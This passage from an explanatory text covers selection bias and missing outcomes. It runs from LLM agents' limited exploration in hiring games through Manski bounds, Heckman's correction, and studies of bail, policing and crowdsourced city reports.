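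Asking the models to be fair or telling them that the city valued diversity only partly worked. Giving them details about each applicant sometimes helped. In a version of the game about resettling refugees, adding age and education lowered the index by 0.70 on average, while adding hair colour and tattoo shape lowered it by 0.42.

The most effective change was to the reward. Wu and colleagues told the models that the mayor would pay a bonus for variety, which would shrink with each hire from a group already hired for that job. They calculated it as 1/(1 + n), where n is the number of people from the same group already hired for that class of job. For example, the first Reku hired for a medical or teaching job earns a full extra point, the second half a point and the third a third of a point. Almost every model then scored below both random choice and people offered the same bonus, though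 Gemini remained biased.

The bonus is a crude incentive because it does not depend on what the agent still has to learn. It keeps rewarding variety after the evidence is clear. When Wu and colleagues gave each group one class of job that really suited it best, the bonus reduced the number of successful hires.

Ordinary training may also discourage exploration. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) put agents in unfamiliar environments with no task except to find out as much as possible, and measured what share of the important places and objects they found. For Qwen3-4B, a small model, that share fell from 28.5 per cent to 18.8 per cent after reinforcement learning that rewarded it for completing tasks.

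A developer can instead supply the exploration from outside the model. *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026) reviews earlier work and reports that language models rarely explored reliably when researchers simply prompted them to make repeated choices, but that fine-tuning and support from a separate algorithm improved their exploration. Arumugam and Griffiths (2025) had a language model carry out the steps of a classical method called posterior sampling. The agent keeps a probability for each possible description of its environment, draws one description at random according to those probabilities, and acts as if it were true. Because a rarely tried option could still be the best, some draws will favour it and the agent will try it again.

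## What selected records can establish without outside evidence

Exploration gives an agent new data, but many organisations have to make decisions using the records they already hold. Econometricians ask what such records would establish if there were an unlimited number of them. A quantity is *identified* if unlimited data and stated assumptions would determine its value, and *partially identified* if they would only narrow it to a range.

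### Bounds with no assumptions

Suppose a court releases 600 of 1,000 defendants before trial, and the police rearrest 150 of them, or 25 per cent. The court wants to know what the rearrest rate would have been if it had released everyone. Let m be the unknown rate among the 400 people it detained. The overall rate is

0.6 × 0.25 + 0.4 × m = 0.15 + 0.4m.

Since m could be anything from 0 to 1, the overall rate lies between 15 and 55 per cent. The economist Charles Manski published the first formal analysis of such bounds in 1989. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined* (Manski 2026) shows that the width of the range equals the share of outcomes that are missing, here 40 per cent. Data on a million defendants would make the court's 60 and 25 per cent figures more precise, but the range would still be 40 points wide.

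Comparisons between groups are even less certain. If the court releases 80 per cent of a second group and the police rearrest 30 per cent of those released, that group's overall rate lies between 24 and 44 per cent. This range falls inside the first group's range, so the records cannot show which group is riskier.

Files that contain only events establish even less. In District A, 200 of 10,000 households have a theft on file, and any of the other 9,800 might have had an unreported theft. The theft rate is therefore between 2 and 100 per cent. In District B it is between 4 and 100 per cent.

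If the outcome is an amount of money with no upper limit, the records can't put an upper bound on the average, but they can still put one on the median. Suppose an insurer's records are missing the size of 20 per cent of losses. The true median would be the 37.5th percentile of the recorded losses if all the missing losses were smaller than the recorded ones, and the 62.5th percentile if they were all larger.

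### Assuming that outcomes are missing at random

Most analysts want a single number, and they usually get one by assuming that outcomes are missing at random. Suppose the court's file shows whether each defendant has a prior record.

| | No prior record | Prior record |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 500 | 500 |
| Released | 400 | 200 |
| Rearrested | 60 (15%) | 90 (45%) |

If the detained defendants in each column are like the released ones, two methods can estimate the rearrest rate for everyone. *Imputation* gives each detained person the rate of similar released people, so 15 per cent of the 500 defendants without a record and 45 per cent of the 500 with one would be rearrested. That is 75 plus 225 people, or 30 per cent of all defendants. *Weighting* counts each released person as more than one, to represent similar people in detention. The court released 80 per cent of defendants without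 a record, so each counts as 1/0.8 = 1.25 people. It released 40 per cent of those with a record, so each counts as 2.5. The 60 and 90 rearrests among released defendants then become 75 and 225, the same totals as with imputation.

Accounting for prior records raised the estimate from 25 to 30 per cent because judges had detained most of the people with a record. But without the assumption, the records would not have narrowed the overall range. The bounds are 12 to 32 per cent for people without a record and 18 to 78 per cent for people with one, which average to the same 15 to 55 per cent.

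Manski (2003) points out in *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions* that no quantity of records can refute the assumption that outcomes are missing at random, because it concerns outcomes that nobody saw. He considers the assumption rarely believable outside an ideal randomised experiment, where chance alone decides which outcomes are missing. Records can refute some assumptions about the overall rate, however. If a consultant assumed that only 10 per cent of all defendants would be rearrested, the 150 rearrests on file would disprove it.

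### Limiting how far the unseen cases can differ

An analyst who finds the missing-at-random assumption too strong can still rule out low values of m. Judges try to detain the riskier defendants. If they succeed even slightly, m is at least 25 per cent, and the overall rate is between 25 and 55 per cent.

The analyst might also set an upper limit using odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. A rearrest rate of 25 per cent means odds of 1 to 3. If the odds among detained people are at most three times as high, they are at most 1 to 1, so m is no more than 50 per cent. The overall rate would then be between 25 and 35 per cent.

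A limit of three is hard to justify. Liu, Wang and Altman (2026) object in *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models* that researchers choose such limits ad hoc and can end up with ranges too wide to use. One check is to compare the limit with a difference between groups in the file. Among released defendants, the odds of rearrest are 4.6 times as high for people with a prior record as for those without. A limit of three therefore assumes that detained and released people differ less than those two groups do.

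It can be easier to work backwards from the decision. Suppose the court would accept any overall rate below 40 per cent. The rate reaches 40 per cent only if m is 62.5 per cent, which would make the odds five times those of the released group. The judges can then discuss whether such a large difference is plausible, without having to agree on the most likely value of m.

### Heckman's correction

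In the 1970s the economist James Heckman developed a model that allows hidden differences between seen and unseen cases and still produces a single answer. This work later contributed to his Nobel prize. The model has one equation for the outcome and one for whether anyone sees it:

y = βx + u

y is seen if γz + v > 0.

Suppose a lender knows the profit y only on loans it approved. Its files contain the features x that affect profit and the features z that affect approval, while u and v stand for everything else that affects profit and approval, respectively. If loan officers notice signs of reliability that are not in the files, approved applicants will tend to have high values of both u and v, and the recorded profits will be too high to represent all applicants.

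Heckman assumed that u and v follow a joint normal distribution, with the variance of v set to 1. The average profit among approved applicants is then

βx + κM(γz), where M(c) = φ(c)/Φ(c).

Here φ and Φ are the density and cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution, and κ is the correlation between u and v times the standard deviation of u. The correction term M, the inverse Mills ratio, is larger when approval is less likely. It is about 0.20 for applicants with a 90 per cent chance of approval, 0.80 at 50 per cent and 1.40 at 20 per cent. The analyst first uses all applicants to estimate the chance of approval, then calculates M for each approved applicant and fits profit to x and M together.

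κ can be estimated using a variable that affects approval but not profit, such as the size of the lender's monthly budget. Suppose the lender approves 90 per cent of a certain type of applicant in months when its budget is large and 20 per cent when it is small. The approved loans earn an average of £139 in large-budget months and £380 in small-budget months. M is 0.195 in large-budget months and about 1.400 in small-budget months, so κ is £241 divided by 1.205, or £200. The average for all applicants of that type is then £139 − £200 × 0.195 = £100. This calculation fails if budgets are small in recessions, when borrowers are also more likely to default, because the budget is then related to profit other than through approval.

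Without such a variable, the same features determine both γz and βx, and the analyst can distinguish selection from the ordinary effect of the features only by the curve in M. That curve is slight over wide ranges. Between approval rates of 16 and 50 per cent, a straight line can match M to within about 0.02, or £4 per loan in this example. Small random errors in the profits can therefore change the estimate drastically. The curve also comes from the assumption of normality, and a different distribution would give a different correction.

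Applied to the court's totals, a version of the model for yes-or-no outcomes gives an overall rearrest rate that depends on the correlation between the hidden causes of rearrest and release. The rate is 25 per cent if they are uncorrelated and about 38 per cent if the correlation is −0.5. Correlations of +1 and −1 give 15 and 55 per cent, which are the bounds that needed no assumptions. All of these correlations fit the court's totals perfectly, so the model gives a single rate only if other information determines the correlation.

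| Assumption about the 400 detained defendants | Their rearrest rate if released | Rate for all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0–100% | 15–55% |
| At least as risky as those released | 25–100% | 25–55% |
| Also, odds at most three times as high | 25–50% | 25–35% |
| Missing at random, given prior record | 37.5% | 30% |
| Normal selection model, correlation −0.5 | 58% | 38% |

The last two rows both give exact answers, and they disagree.

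### The law of decreasing credibility and the Bayesian reply

Manski calls this trade-off the law of decreasing credibility. The more an analyst assumes, the less believable the conclusions become. When one set of assumptions contains another, as in the first three rows of the table, the law follows from probability theory, since two claims together can't be more probable than one of them alone. The law can't be used to rank assumptions when neither contains the other, such as missing at random and a normal selection model. Manski leaves open how to measure credibility. He adds in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice Under Uncertainty* that the trade-off applies to a given set of data and that better data can ease it.

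Manski argues that a wide range accurately reflects what the data establish, and that people who disagree about stronger assumptions can at least agree on it. Statisticians have long resisted such ranges. Cochran, Mosteller and Tukey suggested a cautious treatment of missing survey answers in 1954, but Cochran later judged that it gave values too large to be useful. Manski also criticises choosing the simplest hypothesis that fits the data, because he knows of no serious reason to think simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true. The simplest hypothesis about detained defendants may be that they resemble released ones, but its simplicity is not evidence that they do.

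A Bayesian can reply that bounds leave out relevant judgement. Few people think that every detained defendant would be rearrested, yet the worst-case range treats that possibility like any other. A Bayesian can include such judgement by choosing a prior, a probability distribution that expresses beliefs before seeing the data, for the missing cases too. Suppose an analyst's prior for m averages 40 per cent and puts 95 per cent of its weight between 14 and 70 per cent. Combined with the court's totals, this gives an average of 31 per cent for the overall rate and a 95 per cent interval of 20 to 43 per cent. Assuming that data are missing at random amounts to a prior with all its weight on one value of m, so the Bayesian approach can express more doubt than the usual corrections.

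More records don't reduce that doubt. If the analyst's beliefs about m don't depend on the rate among released people, even a million cases leave the distribution for m unchanged. A colleague who considers every value of m equally likely gets an average of 35 per cent and an interval of 16 to 54 per cent, and the two analysts will still disagree after seeing all the data. A prior is useful for making a decision, but reporting only the 31 per cent hides that part of it came from the analyst.

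### Police force among people already stopped

These methods led to a public dispute over police stops in New York. In the earlier example, officers saw equal numbers of people from two groups and used force in 10 of 100 stops of the first group (10 per cent) and 24 of 300 stops of the second (8 per cent).

Knox and colleagues explain why comparing rates of force per stop between white and minority civilians is misleading. They divide encounters by what the officer would have done if the person had been of another race. For example, officers would stop anyone they saw committing an assault, but they might stop a jaywalker only if that person belonged to a minority. Stops of minority civilians would then include both assaults and jaywalking, while stops of white civilians would all be for assaults. Since a white jaywalker would not have been stopped or subjected to force, the white rate of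 force per stop is the wrong comparison for minority jaywalkers.

Let ρ be the share of minority stops that officers would not have made if the person had been white. The average effect of race on force, among the minority civilians whom officers stopped, is

minority rate per stop − white rate per stop + ρ × white rate per stop.

In the example, if the two groups behave alike, 200 of the 300 stops are extra and ρ is two thirds. The effect is 8 − 10 + 6.7 = 4.7 uses of force per 100 stops, or 14 across the 300 stops. This is correct because 300 people from the first group in the same situations would have experienced 10 uses of force instead of 24.

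Even when ρ is known, the estimate for everyone in the file, including white civilians, is a range. It depends on the rate of force that minority civilians would face in stops that officers would make regardless of race. Knox and colleagues assume that this rate is at least as high as in the extra stops. In the example, it could be as low as 8 per cent, if the 24 uses of force were spread evenly, or as high as 24 per cent, if they all occurred in the 100 unavoidable stops. The average effect over all 400 stops is therefore between 3 and 7 more uses of force per 100 stops, whereas the simple comparison shows 2 fewer.

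The method also assumes that police record every encounter in which they use force, that they never stop white people in situations where they would ignore minorities, and that race is as good as random among encounters with the same recorded features. Knox and colleagues call the last assumption strong, and researchers cannot test it from the records without data on people officers did not stop.

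Knox and colleagues applied the method to about 5 million stops by the New York police between 2003 and 2013, which the economist Roland Fryer had studied earlier. The stop records alone are compatible with almost any value of ρ, the share of stops of Black people that would not have happened had they been white, so Knox and colleagues took values from other studies. One study had compared stops with earlier arrest rates and implied that ρ was 0.32. Another had found that 3.8 per cent of stops of white people, but only 2.5 per cent of similar stops of Black people, produced evidence of the suspected crime. If the stops of Black people that would have happened anyway produced evidence as often as stops of white people, the extra stops must be at least 1 − 2.5/3.8 = 34 per cent of the total, and more if any of the extra stops did produce evidence.

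With a ρ of 0.32, race accounted for at least 15.5 additional uses of handcuffs per 1,000 encounters for Black civilians, while the simple comparison gave 3.9. For Hispanic civilians, with a ρ of 0.35, race accounted for 13 to 15 additional uses per 1,000 encounters, while the simple comparison gave 0.4. Black and Hispanic civilians experienced 779,894 uses of force of any kind. Under the simple comparison, 10 per cent of these would not have happened if the civilians had been white. The corrected estimate was 39 per cent.

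The narrow ranges can mislead because they treat ρ as known. For Black civilians, each 10-point increase in ρ raises the lower limit for handcuffs by about 3.6, and at a ρ of zero the correction disappears. *Erratum* (2020) changed the article's figure for Hispanic civilians pushed against a wall from at least 26 to at least 22 per 1,000, where the simple comparison gave 2.4. *Corrigendum* (Knox, Lowe and Mummolo, 2026) reported that the main table used 0.35 for Black civilians where the text stated 0.32. Neither published correction changes the article's conclusion.

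### The dispute over the assumptions

In *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination*, Gaebler, Cai and colleagues (2020) argued that data on selected people can still reveal discrimination. They considered prosecutors who decide whether to charge people the police have arrested. The arrest may have been discriminatory, but it happened before the prosecutor read the file. A researcher could therefore ask whether the prosecutor would have charged the same person if the file had listed a different race.

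To answer this from records, Gaebler and colleagues must assume *subset ignorability*. Among arrested people with the same recorded features, the race the prosecutor perceives must be independent of the decisions the prosecutor would make under either perceived race. This assumption fails if, for example, prosecutors read witness statements that researchers don't have, and those statements are more common in cases with white defendants.

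In their reply, *Can Racial Bias in Policing Be Credibly Estimated*, Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020) called this assumption a knife-edge condition. If officers stop minorities for jaywalking but stop white people only for assault, the people stopped are not comparable. The assumption would then hold only if officers were equally violent towards jaywalkers and people committing assault, or if several biases cancelled exactly.

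The reply is convincing for police use of force, where the same officer decides whether to stop someone and whether to use force, and unrecorded suspicion can affect both decisions. It is weaker for a prosecutor who works only from a written file, if the researcher has the whole file. Any difference between the arrested groups can then influence the prosecutor only through information the researcher can also see. Gaebler and colleagues say their framework can also cover a single decision-maker, but its main assumption is hardest to defend in that case.

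The two sides also measure different things. In the example, suppose officers would have used force just as often against white people in the same 300 stops. Gaebler and colleagues want to measure the effect of race after the stop, which would then be zero. Knox and colleagues would still count 14 uses of force that happened only because officers stopped people they would have ignored had they been white.

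Zhao, Keele and colleagues (2021), in *A Note on Posttreatment Selection in Studying Racial Discrimination in Policing*, found a difficulty with averages over stopped people. Even if race raises both the chance of a stop and the chance of force afterwards, the average effect among everyone stopped can be negative. They prefer the ratio of the risks of force per encounter, which is

(ratio of force per stop) × (minority-to-white ratio among stops) ÷ (minority-to-white ratio among encounters).

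In the example, this gives 0.8 × 3 ÷ 1 = 2.4, which matches the ratio of the rates among people seen, 2.4 and 1 per cent. The formula does not require Knox and colleagues' assumptions about which stops are discriminatory or how severe they are, but it needs the racial mix of everyone the police see, which stop records lack. Zhao and colleagues used a population survey as a substitute and concluded that the simple comparison might understate the effect of race by a factor of ten or more. Using a survey this way overstates the effect if police see minority residents more often than their share of the population suggests.

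### Measuring an algorithm when some outcomes are missing

An organisation that buys a predictive model faces the same gaps when it checks the model's accuracy. Suppose the court considers a simple algorithm that flags every defendant with a prior record as likely to be rearrested. The figures in the earlier table give the following results.

| Measure | Released defendants only | All defendants, no assumptions | All defendants, missing at random |
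|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 33% | 50% | 50% |
| Share of predictions that are wrong | 28% | 17–57% | 35% |
| Rearrest rate among those flagged | 45% | 18–78% | 45% |
| Share of rearrested people it had flagged | 60% | 36–87% | 75% |

The court can calculate the exact share of people the algorithm flags because this doesn't require knowing their outcomes. For the same reason, it can calculate *statistical parity*, a measure of fairness that compares how often an algorithm gives each group a particular decision. For the other measures, the court can determine only wide ranges unless it makes an assumption about the people it detained.

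Selected records can sometimes show which of two algorithms is more accurate even when they cannot show how accurate either one is. Suppose an old algorithm is wrong about 200 of the 600 released defendants and a new one is wrong about 140. Depending on what the 400 detained defendants would have done, the old algorithm's overall error rate is between 20 and 60 per cent and the new one's is between 14 and 54 per cent. These ranges overlap, but suppose the algorithms make the same prediction for 360 of the detained defendants, so that they are both right or both wrong about each of them. The new algorithm makes 60 fewer errors on the released defendants and could make at most 40 more on the other 40 detained defendants, so it makes between 20 and 100 fewer errors in total, whatever the detained defendants would have done.

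In *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) ask whether an organisation could replace its algorithm with one that is at least as accurate for each of two groups, at least as fair, and better in at least one of these respects. A similar question arises in US employment law, where a hiring practice can be unlawful if a less discriminatory alternative would serve the employer equally well. When accuracy means the share of correct predictions and fairness means statistical parity, they can answer without assuming anything about how outcomes went missing. If a better replacement exists for every possible set of missing outcomes, they can construct a single one that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair in all of those cases.

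For other measures of accuracy and fairness, Liu, Molinari and Velez get an exact answer by assuming that outcomes are missing at random and that every kind of person has some chance of having their outcome observed. Their October 2026 draft contains the theory, and they were still preparing software and applications at that time.

Hospitals often also want to know how a model developed elsewhere will perform on their own patients. In *Beyond the Training Distribution*, Ulichney and Coston (2026) show how to estimate this for any model and any measure of loss. They multiply each observed loss by two weights: how common that kind of patient is in the new hospital relative to the old one, and 1 divided by the chance that the old hospital observed the outcome. If a kind of patient is twice as common in the new hospital and the old one observed the outcome for half of them, each observed loss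 counts four times.

In experiments with intensive care records, the estimate that corrected for both differences tracked the true loss better than estimates that corrected for only one. The method assumes that testing depended only on recorded features, and that patients with the same features have the same risk in both hospitals. Ulichney and Coston acknowledge that neither assumption can be tested directly with the available data.

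Liu, Wang and Altman's method requires less information about the new population but gives only an upper limit on the loss. In their main example, a developer has data from one hospital and wants to know how a model would perform across the United States. National data show how income and education occur together, but give only the average and spread of other causes of selection, such as disability. The method reweights patients by income and education, then multiplies each patient's loss by the largest factor that any value of the other causes could justify. The limit stayed close to the true loss in their experiments.

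The method still requires the hospital's data to include every cause of selection, even those missing from the national data. If patients came to the hospital because of symptoms nobody recorded, and those symptoms also predicted the outcome, the true loss could exceed the limit.

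## How outside evidence can reveal unrecorded events

The court in the earlier example released 600 of 1,000 defendants, and from its records alone, analysts could only place the overall rearrest rate between 15 and 55 per cent. Analysts can narrow such a range with evidence that the usual file leaves out. They can compare officials who handle similar cases, count repeat reports of the same event, use totals from other sources, measure some unrecorded cases directly, or have a language model read the text that comes with each case. All of these methods still require assumptions, but some of those assumptions are easier to check than the ones they replace.

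### Judges who release different numbers of people

In New York City, bail cases usually go to whichever judge is working in the courtroom that day, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. The lenient judges release some people whom the strict ones would have detained, and the outcomes of those people are on file.

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) uses differences in judges' leniency to test algorithms, with a method called contraction. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 defendants out of 100, and a strict judge releases 80 out of a similar 100. A researcher has the algorithm pick the ten riskiest of the lenient judge's 90 to detain as well. The court knows how all 90 behaved, so the researcher can count how many of the remaining 80 missed a hearing, without guessing what any detained person would have done, and compare that number with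 the count for the strict judge's 80.

Contraction can only make a lenient judge's decisions stricter. It can't test an algorithm that would release more people than the most lenient judge, because nobody knows how those extra people would have behaved.

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2017), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues compared judges in this way, using data on 758,027 people arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. Their algorithm predicted whether a defendant would miss court, the only risk that New York law let judges consider. Among cases from the same courthouse, month and day of the week, defendants' recorded characteristics did not vary with the judge's leniency. The most lenient fifth of judges released 82.9 per cent of defendants, and the next fifth released 6.6 percentage points fewer.

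| Change from the most lenient fifth of judges | Extra defendants detained (percentage points) | Fall in missed court dates |
|---|---|---|
| What the next fifth of judges did | 6.6 | 9.9% |
| Algorithm, detaining as many people | 6.6 | 20.1% |
| Algorithm, achieving the same fall | 2.8 | 9.9% |

The stricter judges could have made all their extra detentions from the riskiest 12 per cent of defendants, but only a third of those detentions came from that group. Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* reports a compatible estimate by Ashesh Rambachan, who also studied New York City, that at least 20 per cent of judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct.

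The comparison assumes that released defendants with the same predicted risk are equally risky on average, whichever judge released them. If lenient judges were unusually good at recognising reliable people from their behaviour in court, the algorithm would get credit for the judges' skill. Kleinberg and colleagues looked for signs of this and concluded that it did not explain their results.

Kleinberg and colleagues' best-known estimates are that an algorithm could reduce missed court dates by about 25 per cent without jailing more people, or jail about 42 per cent fewer people without increasing missed dates. These estimates require a stronger assumption than the contraction results do. Both policies would release some people whom judges had detained, and Kleinberg and colleagues inferred those people's outcomes from similar released defendants, which assumes that the outcomes were missing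 at random. They report that the gains remained under fairly extreme assumptions about what judges could see that was not in the data. The contraction results are still better evidence because they use only outcomes that the court observed.

### Extrapolating to a judge who releases everyone

Differences between judges can also help estimate the overall rearrest rate. Suppose the example court has three groups of judges who see similar defendants.

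| Share released | Rearrested, among those released | Possible overall rate |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 25% | 15–55% |
| 75% | 28% | 21–46% |
| 90% | 31% | 28–38% |

The last column shows the possible range of the overall rearrest rate, whatever the detained defendants would have done if released. All three groups of judges see the same mix of people, so the overall rate must lie where the three ranges overlap, between 28 and 38 per cent. A straight line through the three rearrest rates, extended to the point where everyone is released, gives an estimate of 33 per cent. This estimate assumes that the trend stays straight beyond the last group of judges. If the final tenth of defendants are much more dangerous than the trend suggests, the true rate could be close to 38 per cent.

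Even when cases are randomly assigned, the range is valid only if judges affect rearrests solely by deciding whom to release. If lenient judges also order less supervision, the defendants they release may be rearrested more often for that reason.

Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024), in *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, used this kind of extrapolation to correct an algorithm for New York City's bail decisions. They call an algorithm discriminatory if it gives different average scores to Black and white defendants who would behave the same way if released. For an algorithm that adds up weighted inputs, the gap is

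Σ (difference in the input between equally risky Black and white defendants) × (weight on the input).

If Black defendants average 0.5 more past convictions than equally risky white defendants, perhaps because of past bias in policing, and each conviction adds 4 points to the score, the extra convictions add 2 points to the gap between the groups' average scores. Subtracting 0.5 from every Black defendant's conviction count removes those 2 points.

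Equally risky defendants cannot be identified directly, because nobody observes whether detained defendants would have committed misconduct if released. But the calculation requires only the average rate of misconduct and its correlations with race and with each input, which Arnold and colleagues estimated by extrapolating across judges. A conventional algorithm gave Black defendants scores 2.5 percentage points, or 8 per cent, higher than those of white defendants with the same potential for misconduct. The corrected algorithm removed this gap, and its mean squared error was 12.1 per cent lower. That error measure includes detained defendants, so the improvement in accuracy also depends on the extrapolation.

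*Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (2021), an earlier paper by the same economists, studied the judges themselves. It attributed two thirds of the difference in release rates between the city's white and Black defendants to judges releasing white defendants more often than Black defendants of the same risk.

The correction adjusts inputs according to race, which could expose a court to a claim of unequal treatment, but using an uncorrected algorithm could expose it to a claim of unequal impact.

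### Officers who make the most arrests

Police files omit the people officers could have arrested but did not, whereas a court has a list of the people it detained. In *Selection Bias and Racial Disparities in Police Use of Force*, Goncalves, Mello and Weisburst (2025) used data on the officers who arrest the most people to estimate the racial mix of everyone at risk of arrest.

The researchers used data on 134,361 arrests and about 2.2 million shifts in Chicago (2012–2015) and Seattle (2019–2022). They assumed that officers with the same assignment come across the same potential arrestees, and that the most active officers arrest everyone any colleague would arrest. If both assumptions hold, the people those officers arrest have the same racial mix as all potential arrestees.

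Black civilians were 56 per cent of all arrestees but a smaller share of the people arrested by more active officers. Goncalves and colleagues estimate that Black civilians made up about 49 per cent of potential arrestees. By that estimate, the police arrested Black potential arrestees at about 1.3 times the rate of others ((0.56/0.44) ÷ (0.49/0.51)).

This changes the comparison of how often police use force. Officers used force in 2.3 per cent of arrests of non-Black people, and the rate for Black people was 0.55 percentage points higher. If there were equal numbers of Black and non-Black potential arrestees, and police arrested 10,000 of the Black group, they would use force in about 285 of those arrests. They would arrest only about 7,550 of the non-Black group and use force in about 174 of those arrests. The difference is 111 arrests involving force, or 1.1 for every 100 arrests of Black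 people, which is twice the gap in the arrest files.

About 70 per cent of the corrected gap remained after accounting for age, gender and type of offence. Goncalves and colleagues also applied their correction to Roland Fryer's analysis of police shootings, which had found, if anything, that officers were less likely to shoot Black people than other people they encountered. The correction shrank that difference but did not reverse it.

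The assumption about the most active officers could easily fail. An officer who makes many drug arrests might ignore drunk drivers whom a colleague would arrest. *Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design* describes how a related assumption can fail when judges interpret evidence differently. Goncalves and colleagues tested their two assumptions against their data and found no contradiction, but the assumptions could still be wrong in ways the test cannot detect.

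Discrimination is even harder to detect when every officer practises it. If all officers arrest Black people for some minor offence and none arrest white people for it, the white offenders never count as potential arrestees. Goncalves and colleagues present evidence that this did not distort their estimate. Their method also omits force used without an arrest, which made up 38 per cent of incidents in Chicago and 20 per cent in Seattle.

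### Repeat reports of the same problem

Repeat reports allowed Liu and colleagues to tell New York neighbourhoods with few tree problems from those where few people reported them.

A first report shows that a problem exists. After that, the number of further reports depends on how readily people report the problem, and no longer on how common such problems are. If people report independently and at a steady rate, the best estimate of the reporting rate is

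number of repeat reports ÷ total time for which the city counted them.

The count starts just after the first report and ends when an inspector arrives or after a fixed period. If it always ended just before the second report, it would always be zero, whatever the true rate.

For example, two neighbourhoods each have 100 reported potholes, and the city counts repeat reports of each pothole for ten days.

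| | Neighbourhood 1 | Neighbourhood 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported potholes | 100 | 100 |
| Repeat reports | 50 | 200 |
| Reports per pothole per day | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| Average wait for a first report | 20 days | 5 days |
| Share reported within 20 days | 63% | 98% |
| Estimated number of potholes | 158 | 102 |

The last row applies if road crews find and fill any unreported pothole after 20 days. Repeat reports show how fast people report problems, but a city also needs to know how long unreported problems last to estimate how many it missed.

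Liu and colleagues applied the method to New York and more than 900,000 reports in Chicago, and found that some neighbourhoods report three times as fast as others. In New York, reporting was faster in places that were denser, richer and whiter, and where more people had degrees. Areas with higher reporting rates had slightly fewer recorded problems per tree, so a researcher would have been wrong to take a low count as a sign of poor reporting.

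These delays add to the city's own delays. Counting from when they began, the most dangerous tree problems typically lasted up to 2 days in Manhattan and 14 in Queens. The parks department is considering sending inspectors to areas where reporting is slow, without waiting for a call.

The method works best for things like potholes, which strangers come across separately. It works badly for bedbugs in a flat, because the people who might report them live together and will probably agree on who should call. The method also requires the city to log duplicate reports instead of discarding them.

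Even for trees, the simple model did not fit perfectly, because far more problems had no repeat reports than a steady rate would produce. Liu and colleagues therefore added a term for these cases, which were about two thirds of the total by the model's estimate. Their estimated delays leave out this term and are more reliable for comparing places than as exact waiting times. They also tested the method on storms, where they knew roughly when the damage had occurred.

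### Using neighbouring areas to find unreported floods

Repeat reports are less useful after a storm. In New York's flood data, 96.5 per cent of areas had either one report or none. *A Bayesian Spatial Model to Correct Under-Reporting in Urban Crowdsourcing* (Agostini, Pierson and Garg, 2024) instead uses the fact that nearby areas tend to flood together. If an area has no reports but its neighbours have many, it probably flooded too.

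Their model gives every census tract, a small area used for population counts, a hidden state of flooded or dry. The probability that a tract flooded, given the states of its neighbours, is

1 / (1 + exp[−2(θ₀ + θ₁S)]),

where S adds 1 for each flooded neighbour and subtracts 1 for each dry one. θ₀ sets how common floods are, and θ₁ sets how strongly they cluster. After Hurricane Ida in September 2021, the estimate of θ₁ was 0.15. With this value, changing one neighbour from dry to flooded multiplies a tract's odds of flooding by e^0.6, or about 1.8.

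The model then accounts for the absence of a report. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that a tract flooded, based on neighbouring tracts. If residents report 60 per cent of floods, the lack of a report lowers that chance to 29 per cent. If they report 10 per cent, it falls only to 47 per cent. The model estimates each tract's reporting rate from its population's size, income, race, education, age and home ownership.

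Agostini and colleagues fitted the model to reports from roughly the first four hours of the storm, when 177 of the city's 2,221 tracts had reported flooding. They then used it to predict which other tracts would report flooding over the following days. The model had an AUC of 0.680, compared with 0.647 for a simple count of neighbouring tracts that had reported. A version that gave every tract the same reporting rate did as well, at 0.682. Nobody had measured the floods, and the test checked predictions only against later reports, so it could not show whether varying the rates improved the estimates of flooding.

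In simulations, where the researchers knew which tracts had flooded, the model with varying rates had an AUC of 0.642 for unreported floods, compared with 0.520 for the version with equal rates. But the researchers had used the first model to generate those floods and reports, so its formula was already correct.

Across three storms combined, Agostini and colleagues estimated that the average reporting rate for white residents was 24 per cent higher than for Black residents and 18 per cent higher than for Hispanic residents. When they used the model to choose 100 unreported tracts for inspection, letting reporting rates vary brought non-white residents' share of the people served closer to their share of the population.

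The model assumes that nobody reports a flood that did not happen. It can also mistake low reporting across a district for a lack of flooding. This happens when residents throughout the district distrust the city for reasons unrelated to their income, age or other recorded characteristics. A shared drain could connect floods in ways that a map of neighbouring tracts does not capture.

### Known totals

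Sometimes an organisation knows how common an event is overall but not who experienced it. Balachandar, Garg and Pierson (2024), in *Domain Constraints Improve Risk Prediction When Outcome Data Is Missing*, used such a total to estimate breast cancer risk among 54,746 women aged 45 or under in the UK Biobank. Over ten years, 51 per cent of them had a mammogram, and about 3 per cent of those tested received a cancer diagnosis. National statistics suggested a rate of 2 per cent for all women of this age. If m is the rate among untested women, then

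0.51 × 3% + 0.49 × m = 2%,

so m is about 1 per cent.

A total determines only the average risk among untested women. To estimate each woman's risk, Balachandar and colleagues built a model in which cancer depends on recorded features and one hidden factor, which can also influence who gets tested. Heckman's selection model is a special case of their model. They assumed that some features, such as height, affect testing only through the risk of cancer, while others, including age and race, could also affect it directly.

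Without the known total, the model learned that breast cancer risk rises and then falls with age, contrary to medical research. The error came from who gets tested. The UK invites women for routine screening from age 50, so younger women who have a mammogram often have a particular reason for it. Women who joined the study in their early forties reached 50 during the ten years, and many of them had only a routine test. Older women could therefore appear less at risk than younger women among those tested. With the total included, the model learned that risk rises with age.

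Balachandar and colleagues could check the results for some of the untested women because they returned for a later visit. Of those in the highest fifth of predicted risk, 4.1 per cent were then diagnosed with cancer, compared with 1.6 per cent in the lowest fifth. The women who returned may not represent those who did not.

Small errors in the total can have large effects on m. If the true rate for all women were 2.5 per cent instead of 2, m would double to about 2 per cent. Incidence statistics count only diagnosed cancers, so they are too low if many cancers go undiagnosed. They could also be too high for the Biobank if its volunteers are healthier than other women. Giving the model a range for the total at least makes its estimates reflect this uncertainty.

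### Surveys and random audits

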